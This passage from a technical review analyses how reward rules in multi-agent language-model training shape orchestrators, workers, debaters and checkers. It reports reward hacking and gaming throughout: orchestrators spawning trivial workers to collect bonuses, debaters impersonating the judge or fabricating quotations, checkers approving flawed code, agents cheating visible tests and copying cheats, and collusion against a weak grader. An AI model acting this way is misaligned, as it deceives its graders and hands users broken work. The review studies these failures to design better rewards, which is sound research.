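An orchestrator can collect both bonuses without delegating anything useful. In this invented example, $\lambda_1$ starts at 0.2 and $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is 1 whenever the orchestrator creates several workers.

| Orchestrator's behaviour | Success rate | Subtasks finished | Reward early on | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
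| Delegates the task badly | 45% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Delegates the task well | 70% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Works alone and gives workers trivial jobs | 60% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Early in training, the bonuses mean that even bad delegation earns more reward than working alone, which encourages the orchestrator to practise delegating. But trivial jobs earn even more, because the finishing bonus deters jobs that are too vague or too large to complete, while a job such as "count to three" earns it in full. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide a task well could learn to assign trivial jobs instead.

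*Kimi K2.5* calls the parallel term an "instantiation reward", and a worker counts as an instantiation even if it has nothing useful to do. Zhang instead describes the term as a reward for genuine speed-up, which would be harder to fake.

Once the weights reach zero, padding gets the same reward as working alone, so training no longer encourages the habit but doesn't discourage it either. The limit on critical steps barely helps, because extra workers don't add to the count as long as none takes longer than the slowest useful one. In the example with workers of 12, 8 and 10 steps, seven duplicates of the 12-step job would raise the workers' total from 30 steps to 114 and leave the critical steps at 13. The score for the result is much harder to get without useful work, but an orchestrator can get it by answering from its own knowledge without using the workers' reports.

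Padding can also make a system look fast. If speed-up is total steps divided by critical steps, those seven duplicates raise it from 2.4 to 8.8. *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026), a paper on research agents, warns that redundant workers can inflate speed-up, and reports speed-up alongside answer quality, critical steps and total tokens.

Even when an orchestrator delegates to improve the result, the gain may not justify the cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested the workers built into OpenAI's Codex on randomly drawn programming tasks and found a small gain over one agent at several times the cost. The gain was large on some hard tasks. On a task to rebuild a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 per cent of the hidden tests alone and 77 per cent with workers. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent alone, and workers added 2 percentage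 points. An orchestrator that learned to delegate with the older model could keep delegating with the newer one, even though most of the benefit had gone.

Penalizing token use would break the tie between padding and working alone. The orchestrator's penalty should cover its workers' tokens as well as its own, because it decided to create those workers. Ruan and colleagues use such an objective, defined as success minus a multiple of the run's cost. They optimized for it by repeatedly rewriting the orchestrator's prompt based on past runs, without changing the weights. On GAIA, this cut the average cost by 18.5 per cent and raised the success rate by 3 percentage points.

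### Two models, two sets of advantages

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train both levels, each as a separate model. In their method, M-GRPO, a main agent plans and writes the answer, and a worker model searches the web for it, often several times in one run. The main agent's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a valid format. The worker's reward for each search job is

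$$R_{\text{worker}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{main}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{judge}}$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is 1 if the main agent's answer is right and $r_{\text{judge}}$ is another language model's rating of how well the worker did its subtask. An output in an invalid format earns nothing at either level.

In the hospital example, suppose the judge gives 1 for a good report and 0 for a bad one. If Central's worker reads the wrong row, it gets 0.1 and the other two workers get 0.6 each. If the orchestrator overlooks a correct report, all three workers get 0.6. The judge's scores therefore distinguish a worker's error from a merging failure, which a shared reward cannot do. The right score is less clear when the instruction leaves out the year, because the worker followed the instruction but did not help answer the question. The orchestrator gets 0.1 in all four cases, so its reward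 does not indicate whether it should change its plan, its instructions or its merging.

Hong and colleagues call the balance between the weights of 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, because it trades off the noise of a team score against the risk that workers optimize for the judge's approval. But the published comparisons vary which agents are trained and how the software matches up their runs, and none of them varies these weights.

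The main agent and the worker have separate baselines, much like the per-agent normalisation in Dr. MAS. The system makes eight attempts at each question, and the software compares the main agent's eight rewards with one another. The worker may run twice in one attempt and ten times in another, so the software adjusts every attempt to eight worker runs, copying randomly chosen runs if there are too few and dropping some if there are too many. It then compares all 64 worker rewards with their common average.

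This has two side effects. First, each run in an attempt with $d$ worker runs gets an average weight of $8/d$, so a run in an attempt with two runs counts four times as much as one in an attempt with eight. ReMA's division by the number of turns, which Zhang and colleagues linked to idle agents, has a similar form. But here the worker doesn't choose how often it runs, and the factor doesn't enter the main agent's update, so it can't directly train the main agent to delegate less. Second, the common average mixes different subtasks, which adds noise because a worker with an easy lookup will usually look better than one with a hard search, whatever their skill.

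Hong and colleagues started the orchestrator and the worker from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and first trained both on easy questions to teach them the correct formats. They then moved to hard questions, training either both models or only the orchestrator. Training both did consistently better on GAIA and two other sets of web research questions. Both versions earned higher rewards in training than a single agent, although the single agent trained on half as many chips.

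### One model in both roles

Mo and colleagues chose the simplest alternative in MATPO, which uses one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as both planner and worker, with different system prompts. MATPO scores the planner's final answer, compares that score with those of other attempts at the same question, and gives the resulting advantage to the planner and every worker in that attempt. The reward also includes a tenth for well-formed tool calls. Because the reward is almost entirely shared, it cannot distinguish between any of the four explanations for the hospital answer.

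MATPO did better than a single agent trained with GRPO on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.2% | 42.6% |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.1% | 33.0% |
| FRAMES | 56.2% | 63.6% |

The lead on GAIA-text is about 11 of its 103 questions. *Who Deserves the Reward?*, which compares MATPO with SHARP, reports a smaller average lead for MATPO, at 2.9 points. Mo and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the planner's ability to order another search when one fails. That advantage comes from having workers at all. Without a version that froze the workers or gave them separate credit, the results provide little evidence about the credit rule.

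MATPO's published objective divides each attempt's update by the total length of the planner's and workers' text. Each token in a failed attempt of 40,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the blame it would get in a failed attempt of 10,000. Padding an attempt with needless workers dilutes the blame for a failure and the credit for a success equally.

*From Delegation to Coordination* also trains the orchestrator and its workers on complete runs, but it passes the team's advantage to workers according to what each worker's report contributed. This has a similar aim to SHARP's method.

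### Learning from workers' complaints

A worker often detects that its instruction is unclear long before anyone scores the answer. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these early signals to train the orchestrator. In its system, POrchestra, a worker can pause at any point to request a different goal, more context, another tool or a larger budget. The request describes the worker's progress, the requested change and the evidence for it. The orchestrator can then revise the job or stop it, and the worker keeps its earlier work if it continues.

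The training method, OPOD, turns such a request into a lesson in three stages:

1. A copy of the orchestrator's own model reads the original decision, the worker's steps and the request, and judges whether the decision caused the problem. An ambiguous goal counts against the orchestrator. A goal that became outdated because the user changed the task does not.
2. If the decision was at fault, the model writes advice, such as "name the year".
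3. The software adds the advice to the orchestrator's original context and checks how the same model would now decide. Training moves the orchestrator towards that decision even when the advice is absent.

The loss, which training tries to make small, combines this lesson with the final score:

$$L=-R\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\lambda\sum_{t\in F} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid s_t,H_t)\big)$$

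$R$ is the score of the run, $F$ the set of decisions at fault, $H_t$ the advice and $\pi^{+}$ the model with the advice in its context. The second term measures how far the orchestrator's choices are from the advised ones. The first term has no baseline, so if a failed run scores 0, the orchestrator learns nothing from that term and learns only from the workers' requests.

Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen orchestrator and tested it on GAIA and on GAIA2, where conditions change while the agents work. The table gives success rates in per cent.

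| Training of the orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 29.7 |
| Imitating expert runs | 72.4 | 43.8 |
| Imitation, then final score only | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| Imitation, then worker feedback only | 75.8 | 46.1 |
| Imitation, then both | 77.9 | 49.2 |

Most of the gain on GAIA2 came from imitation. Adding worker feedback to the final score improved performance by 1.8 points on GAIA (about three of its 165 questions) and 3.1 points on GAIA2. As one would expect, the improvement was larger, at nearly 8 points, on the GAIA2 tasks that required the agents to adapt to changes or act at the right time.

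In the hospital example, this method would help most with the instruction. Central's worker could ask which year the user meant, and the orchestrator would learn to specify it next time. The method would help less with the other problems. A worker that misreads a table without noticing has no problem to report, no worker sees the merging step, and a worker that the orchestrator never created can't report a flaw in the plan. The judge also shares the orchestrator's blind spots, because it is the same model. And since workers have more reason to request extra tools and budget than to return them, the orchestrator might learn to hand out too much.

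### Should the workers learn too?

Freezing the workers mainly protects them from updates based on misassigned credit. It also keeps their behavior constant throughout training, so what the orchestrator learns about them stays accurate. Their mistakes still lower the orchestrator's score, as they would in joint training.

When the workers are frozen, only the orchestrator can adapt. If the workers tend to leave dates out of their reports, the orchestrator can learn to request dates. It can't improve how they search, though, and it may correctly learn not to use them. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with the frozen workers, but could reach 80 per cent with trained ones. While the workers stay frozen, its best option is to work alone, and a bonus for creating workers only delays that outcome. Joint training could reach the higher rate, provided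 the orchestrator keeps delegating long enough for the workers to improve.

The comparison by Hong and colleagues is the most direct evidence, and it favours training both levels. However, some of the gain may come from extra supervision, because the jointly trained worker also learned from the judge's ratings, which the version with a frozen worker did not use. The benchmark scores also average three evaluations of each model, not three training runs, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Their system had only one worker model, whereas Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can direct up to 100 workers at once. Misdirected credit is a bigger problem with that many workers, and Moonshot has not published a comparison with joint training.

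Workers can also learn from worked examples, without any share of the team's reward. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor by reinforcement learning with frozen workers, and also tests a setup that trains the workers too, by supervised fine-tuning. Workers trained this way learn to match the examples, even if those don't suit the orchestrator they will work for.

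## Rewards in debate systems

In a debate, agents argue over the answer, whereas an orchestrator decides alone which of its workers' findings to use. The debaters' rewards affect whether they argue honestly, give in or bluff.

Researchers use "debate" for two arrangements. In the first, opponents defend different answers, or one defends a solution that the other attacks, and each tries to convince a judge. Opponents usually have to keep their side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that are more capable than their judge. In the second, peers answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. They are supposed to change their minds when they read a better argument.

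### One right agent and two wrong ones

Four reward rules cover most debate systems.

- Winning pays an agent when the judge picks its side, at the other side's expense.
- Own correctness pays an agent when its own final answer is right.
- Agreement pays an agent the share of the other agents that end with the same answer.
- Team correctness pays every agent when the majority's final answer is right, so it is a shared reward.

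Suppose agent A says that 3.5 hours is 210 minutes, while B and C say 230. Each agent can hold firm, yield to the other answer, or mislead the others by inventing evidence for its own. Among peers, assume that invented evidence convinces all the other agents, who otherwise hold firm. In front of a judge, B and C form one side and split its reward. The judge picks the right answer 70 per cent of the time, invented evidence shifts that by 20 percentage points, and an agent that yields gets nothing. The table gives expected rewards, and all the numbers are hypothetical.

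| Rule | A holds firm | A yields | A misleads | B holds firm | B yields | B misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Own correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Team correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding agents for winning a debate gives them no reason to concede and gives both sides a reason to bluff. Rewarding agreement gives an agent with the right answer an incentive to abandon it when the other agent disagrees. Deshmukh and colleagues avoided this second problem in their science teams by rewarding agreement only when the agreed answer was right.

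Rewarding team correctness encourages agent B to yield. If the other two agents keep their answers, they outvote agent A, so A gets no reward whether it holds firm or yields. Holding firm can earn A a reward only if another agent may still switch. If B switches half the time, A's expected reward is 0.5 for holding firm and 0 for yielding.

Rewarding each agent for its own correctness looks best in the table, since it rewards A for holding firm and B for yielding, but it can also teach agents to yield whenever they are outnumbered, because they don't know in advance who is right. Suppose that an outnumbered agent is right 20 per cent of the time and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time. Always yielding earns 0.7 on average, and always holding firm earns 0.2. An agent that could tell when to yield would earn 0.9, but until it learns to do so, training favours always yielding. If every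 outnumbered agent yields, the discussion ends with the same answer as an immediate vote.

### Why opponents have no reason to collude

The best argument for rewarding the winner is that two opponents then have nothing to gain by working together. If one debater receives $r$ and the other $1-r$, their rewards always add up to 1, so no agreement between them can raise both, however many rounds they play.

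Suppose a solution contains an error that the judge notices 20 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent of the time when a critic points it out. If the solver and critic both received a reward $r$ of 1 for the judge's approval and 0 otherwise, the critic would earn 0.8 on average by keeping quiet and 0.2 by exposing the error. If the critic instead receives $1-r$, it earns 0.2 by keeping quiet and 0.8 by exposing the error. Opposed rewards discourage the two agents from working together to satisfy a weak judge. They also make judging easier, since checking an error that the critic has located takes less skill than finding it.

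This protection has limits. With three debaters, two can gain together at the third's expense. If the designer also penalises long messages, the total reward is no longer fixed, and two debaters can both gain by keeping the exchange short. As in any tournament, a debater also gains as much by damaging its opponent's case as by improving its own.

The main objection to debate rewards is that the judge decides who wins, so training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Honest argument is the better strategy only if a false claim is easier to expose than to make convincing. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that once debaters become more capable than the judge, training can reinforce errors that the judge finds plausible but can't follow. A critic can exploit the same weakness by inventing a flaw in a correct solution.

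### Does training to win help the judge?

The most direct test comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths. The model wrote solutions in the role of Alice and criticised them in the role of Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not for training.

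For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. Alice soon learned to manipulate the judge, mostly by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions did this. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate.

With Bob in training, the judge's verdicts stayed at about their initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse after its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 without Bob. Training on the true answers reached 77.3. So debate mainly kept the judge from getting worse. This matters most on tasks with no answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

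Bob's behaviour partly supports the objection about persuasion. Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words, and they consider manipulation of the judge the default outcome without such limits. When they weakened the judge, Bob learned to fabricate quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question. A rebuttal from Alice made the weakened judge more reliable, although she relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

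The reward also overrode the prompt. Bob's standard prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later, and ended up behaving the same way as a Bob whose prompt told him to attack.

Other results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the solver more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious criticisms. They suggest that the maths problems in that experiment were too easy for the model. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who selected the best of several critiques instead of training a critic. Adding a critic made answers more accurate, but optimising the critic improved accuracy little further.

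Studies of debate without training suggest when it helps a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic tasks when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In two model pairings where debate made no difference, judges checked much less once they had a critique to read. Human judges may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference for debaters whose prompts made winning the main objective and forbade them to concede.

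### ColMAD's case against winning

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that both competition and consensus give debaters the wrong goal, which leads to what they call "debate hacking". Competing debaters misstate the task's requirements and make overconfident claims to win over the judge. Debaters who seek consensus repeat each other's arguments and drop disagreements the judge needed to hear. In ColMAD, the alternative the paper proposes, each debater is asked to supply whatever evidence the other has missed.

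They support this with a model of a judge who weighs all the evidence perfectly. Debaters can say anything at no cost, and each message can shift the judge's belief by only a limited amount. The judge picks a decision rule $J$, and the debaters then settle into an equilibrium $e$, in which neither gains by changing its messages alone. The model defines the error of competitive and collaborative debate as

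$$V_{\text{comp}}=\min_J\max_e P(\text{error}),\qquad V_{\text{coll}}=\min_J\min_e P(\text{error})$$

Competitive debate has an equilibrium in which the judge ignores the debaters, so they have no reason to say anything informative. The judge then does as well as without a debate. In collaborative debate, each debater is rewarded for the information its message adds about the true answer, so uninformative messages earn nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that collaboration is at least as good as consensus, which is at least as good as competition.

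That ranking depends heavily on the definitions. The formula uses the worst equilibrium (the max over $e$) for competition and the best one for collaboration, and the paper's definition of consensus also uses the best. So the proof shows that competition doesn't guarantee any improvement, but it doesn't show that competition usually brings none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate has informed judges in other experiments.

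The paper also claims that any new information strictly lowers the judge's error, which is not always true. If the judge is 90 per cent sure of an answer and a message moves this to 80 or 95 per cent, the judge still gives the same answer. Finally, the model assumes that someone can pay debaters for information about the truth, but that information is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer.

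The experiments tested prompts, not rewards. ColMAD's prompts ask debaters to quote their evidence, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are, and software checks that the quotations are exact. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers, and the first model in each pair also served as the judge. The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 combines the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, and gives more weight to the share found.

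| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did far worse than one model working alone. ColMAD's lead over consensus was much smaller, at 0.6 to 2.6 points. ColMAD with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small scored below GPT-4o-mini alone.

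The F2 score gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms, so it favours debaters that raise many alarms. ColMAD's published scores for one pair of debaters on maths problems imply that the pair caught every mistake but that about 36 per cent of its alarms were false. In competitive debate, one debater has to argue that the answer contains no mistake. When that debater wins on an answer that does contain one, the F2 score falls by much more than it rises when the debater wins on a sound answer. This explains only part of the gap between ColMAD and competitive debate, because competitive debate also did much worse on the F1 score, which weights catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms equally.

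Chen and colleagues propose training debaters to provide information but have not tried it. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters to win and found a benefit, so the poor results of competitive prompts are not enough to predict how competitive training would turn out.

### MAPoRL pays for revising and persuading

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained peers that revise their answers and vote. A separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Agent $i$'s reward for its answer $s_{t,i}$ in round $t$ is

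$$R_{t,i}=\frac{V(s_{t,i})+\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_j V(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}}$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score, $A$ the number of agents and $\gamma$ a discount on later rounds. This mixes own correctness with the later correctness of the whole team. In a debate of two rounds with no discount, suppose A starts with the right answer and the verifier is perfect. A's first answer earns 0.83 if A keeps it and one of its two peers adopts it, but 0.5 if everyone ends up wrong.

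Park and colleagues then added bonuses for corrections between rounds. An agent that corrects its own answer receives $\alpha_1$ if most of the others were already right and $\alpha_0$ if most were wrong. When the majority corrects itself, an agent receives $\beta_1$ if its own earlier answer was right and $\beta_0$ if it was wrong. The reasoning behind $\beta_0$ is that a wrong answer may still contain a useful idea. Changes from right to wrong bring penalties of the same size.

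The table shows the effect of raising one bonus at a time from 0 to 2. Each figure is the rate of changes from wrong to right minus the rate of changes from right to wrong, in percentage points.

| Bonus | Whose answer changes | Situation | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | Agent's | Majority was right | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| $\alpha_0$ | Agent's | Majority was wrong | 6.8 | 6.8 |
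| $\beta_1$ | Majority's | Agent was right | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| $\beta_0$ | Majority's | Agent was wrong | −2.3 | −2.0 |

These figures come from the published rates of each kind of change. The paper's text gives different effects for the last three bonuses, including a 17.2 per cent gain from $\beta_0$, because two column headings in its tables are swapped and one baseline has an arithmetic error. The $\beta_1$ row also depends on the assumption that one printed rate is ten times too large.

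Only $\alpha_1$ had a clear effect, mainly by making agents less likely to leave a correct majority. The share of cases in which they did so fell from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent. The $\alpha_0$ bonus was meant to help agents resist a wrong majority, but the share that gave in to one stayed at 5.6 per cent.

Training with the basic reward mattered more than the bonuses. Over three rounds of discussion, the accuracy of three untrained copies of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model on school maths fell from 67.7 to 64.0 per cent. The accuracy of copies trained together only on a language task rose from 67.7 to 72.0 per cent. Trained and untrained models did about equally well alone, so the trained copies seem to have improved by making better use of one another's answers. Supervised training on the best examples of discussions from untrained teams did not have the same effect, and third-round accuracy was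 11 points lower than without it.

Park and colleagues argue that agents need to train together because cooperation pays only if the partner also cooperates. In their simplest model, an agent can share an unfinished idea, which is right with probability $R_{\text{col}}$, or give a conventional answer, which is right with the higher probability $R_{\text{ind}}$. If sharing leads to a joint solution worth $R_{\text{syn}}$, and the partner shares with probability $\pi$, the agent should share when

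$$(R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}$$

When $R_{\text{syn}}$, $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$ are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the partner has to share at least half the time. An agent that trains with a less cooperative partner learns not to share, but two agents that train together can both become more likely to share.

### Promising points for the right answer

A designer could try to get the same effect without training by telling agents that only correctness counts. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, gave this instruction to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Groups of three agents answered questions and then revised their answers over two rounds. Many groups were less accurate after discussion than if they had voted before it. On a general knowledge test, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell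 from 40 to 28 per cent. Agents most often abandoned a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

Wynn and colleagues then promised each agent in its prompt a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise its total payoff. They took the idea from studies in which people gave less partisan answers to factual questions when researchers paid them for accuracy. The promise did not significantly reduce the number of agents that abandoned correct answers, and in many cases it rose.

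The prompt promised agent A a payoff for the correctness of its own answer. This gives A a strong reason to hold firm unless it believes its peers are probably right, in which case yielding maximises the same payoff. Because the payoff was only promised in the prompt and not used as a training reward, the result provides little evidence about training agents on their own correctness.

### How much of it is conformity?

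In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with self-correction, in which each agent revises its own answer without reading anyone else's. They used teams of ten identical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and did not beat self-correction in any of six comparisons. On hard science and logic questions, Qwen teams scored 60.7 per cent with debate and 66.7 with self-correction.

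In those debates, agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but copies of one model often agree even without debate. On average, 81.7 per cent of agents gave the same answer with self-correction and 90.1 per cent with debate. Conformity probably explains much of that difference, but not most of the agreement.

They also blame the vote, because these Qwen agents corrected 18.9 per cent of their wrong answers and spoiled only 12.9 per cent of their right ones. But if about 60 per cent of the answers were right to begin with, the agents corrected 7.6 per cent of all answers and spoiled 7.7 per cent, which left no overall gain for the vote to discard.

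Debate most clearly harmed the Ministral model on maths. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading their peers' work. At least one agent had the right answer on 53 per cent of the problems, but the team answered only 21 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent for self-correction. Debate also made the agents agree less, so simple conformity doesn't explain the result. Reading nine other solutions seems to have confused them.

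### Rewards that try to prevent collapse

One remedy is to train agents to stay consistent. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, found that teams which ended with a wrong answer had changed their minds and disagreed more often than teams which ended with a right one. Their method, UDPO, therefore uses a reward with four parts:

$$R_i=\alpha_i\, r_{\text{stable}}+\beta_i\, r_{\text{agree}}+\gamma_i\, r_{\text{confident}}+\lambda_i\, r_{\text{correct}}$$

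The reward has separate terms for agents keeping their answers, agreeing with one another throughout the debate, reaching a clear final decision, and getting the majority answer right. The weights on these terms differ by agent, and agents that waver more receive stronger rewards for stability.

Only the last part depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose all four weights are 1. If A persuades both B and C to change to 210 in one round, the team earns about 0.33 for stability, 0.67 for agreement, 1 for a clear decision and 1 for correctness, or 3 in total. Three agents that give the wrong answer, 230, from the start and never change it also earn 3. If A gives in to the other two, the team earns 2.33, more than if A holds firm and convinces nobody. So unless correctness has a large weight, this reward can encourage the conformity it should prevent.

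The reported results are still strong. Teams of five scored 92.3 per cent on school maths, compared with 68.4 without training and 75.8 with the best other training method. Removing the reward for stability lowered the score to 86.5, and removing the reward for agreement lowered it to 88.2. Agreement may help here because the majority was usually right even before training. Tang and colleagues did not report results for rewarding correctness alone, so it's unclear how much the other rewards add.

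Another approach leaves the debaters unchanged and trains a small model to decide which messages each one reads. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, reward this model for the effect of each message. It gains $2a$ when a message turns a wrong answer into a right one and loses $2a$ when a message does the reverse, where $a$ is larger in later rounds. It also gains $a$ for withholding a message from an agent that is already right. These rewards resemble MAPoRL's bonuses for revising, but they go to the model that chose the message, so they don't train debaters to hold firm or give in.

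The method scored 68.2 per cent on hard maths, compared with 65.7 for full debate, in which every agent reads everything, and 64.0 for a vote among independent answers that used slightly more compute. It beat full debate by 1.2 and 2.7 points on two other benchmarks. Each test set had only 100 questions, and scores varied by about 1.5 to 3.3 points between runs, so the gains are uncertain. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) also trains controllers to choose what each debater reads, but rewards the controllers only when the final answer is right.

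Changing the rules of the discussion may also help. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) requires an agent to give a specific reason for any answer it adopts, so that it can't simply copy its peers. In one test set, 15.2 per cent of questions had no majority answer after one round of ordinary debate, compared with 0.4 per cent under this rule. The agents' reasoning also became more consistent.

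## Collusion against the grader

Agents collude when they cooperate in a way that increases their rewards and harms the person or grader they answer to. Many pipelines reward their agents for a common result, so every agent benefits when the grader is satisfied, whether or not the work is good. Debate opponents, by contrast, have nothing to gain by working together. Agents can collude without exchanging messages or agreeing on a plan, as long as each agent's behaviour earns reward because of what the others do.

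Suppose a coder writes a program, a checker reviews it, and a grader, which is another language model, reads both and gives a score without running the program. If the checker finds a bug and the coder fixes it, their teamwork improves both the score and the program. The agents are colluding if the checker finds the bug but approves the program because a bad review would lower the score, since they gain while the user gets a broken program. The agents cooperate in both cases, so private messages and mutual help are not by themselves evidence of collusion.

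A shared mistake can look like collusion. If the coder and checker are copies of one model and both believe that every fourth year is a leap year, the checker will approve the coder's faulty calendar without colluding. Anthropic found that copies of a model often act alike for no strategic reason. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a code repository the same name. In another, agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both are worse off if both do it. The agents could talk, yet they all betrayed one another at the same time and lowered their own rewards, whereas colluding agents would have cooperated to raise them.

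Agents can also exploit the same flaw separately. Two coders on unrelated tasks might each discover that the grader gives higher scores to long comments, and each would gain even if the other stopped. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agents based on six frontier models and tasks where an agent could cheat to pass an automatic check. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the shared record of teammates' work was still empty.

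Cheating also spread by example. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Copying differs from collusion because an agent can use a copied cheat without its teammate's help. It also needs a different remedy, since a better reward for the checker won't stop a cheat from spreading if the record still shows it after the checker has caught it.

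### Why a checker approves bad work

The table uses invented numbers to show the grader's score in the example with the coder and checker. The grader gives more weight to the review than to its own reading of the program, so the review affects the score more than the program does.

| | Program is sound | Program is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Checker reports an error | 0.3 | 0.2 |

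Under a shared reward, the checker receives the same score as the coder. It gains 0.6 by approving a flawed program, so training teaches it to approve everything. The coder then has little reason to write sound programs, since sound programs earn only 0.1 more than flawed ones.

Letting the coder repair the program helps only if repairs usually work. Suppose a successful repair earns 0.9 and a failed one 0.2. Then reporting the error earns more than approving the flawed program only if more than 86 per cent of repairs succeed. The success rate may be lower than that on hard tasks, where a checker is most useful.

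The designer could instead give the checker a reward of 1 for each reported error that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts 90 per cent of reports about real errors and 40 per cent of reports about invented ones, the checker's expected reward is 0.9 for each real error it reports and 0.4 for each invented one.

| | Program is sound | Program is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | 0 | 0 |
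| Checker reports an error | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The checker no longer gains by approving a flawed program, but it now gains by falsely reporting errors in sound ones. A penalty for rejected reports can correct this. With a penalty of 1, the average reward for reporting an error is −0.2 if the program is sound and 0.8 if it is flawed, so the checker gains by reporting whenever it estimates the probability of a flaw at more than 20 per cent. A penalty of 2 raises that threshold to 53 per cent.

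No penalty works if the grader accepts invented errors as often as real ones, because the checker's reward then doesn't depend on whether the errors are real. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained began to fabricate quotations when they weakened its judge. The bonus also has to stay out of the coder's reward, because otherwise the coder can earn more by planting obvious errors for the checker to find.

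Rewarding agents for their judged contributions has similar weaknesses. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that it invites free-riding and false claims of credit, and may lead agents to obscure their work so that others can't claim it. In SEPO, agents rate one another, but the damage is limited because their ratings can't outweigh a verified answer. A weak grader doesn't provide a verified answer, so this safeguard is missing.

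### Three agents and a weaker grader

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Andrew Park, tested whether the credit rule affects how much a team exploits such a grader. Three agents, each an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its own adapter, solved coding problems in a group chat of up to eight turns. Their prompts described the chat as private, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model read the whole chat and the final program and gave a score from 0 to 1.

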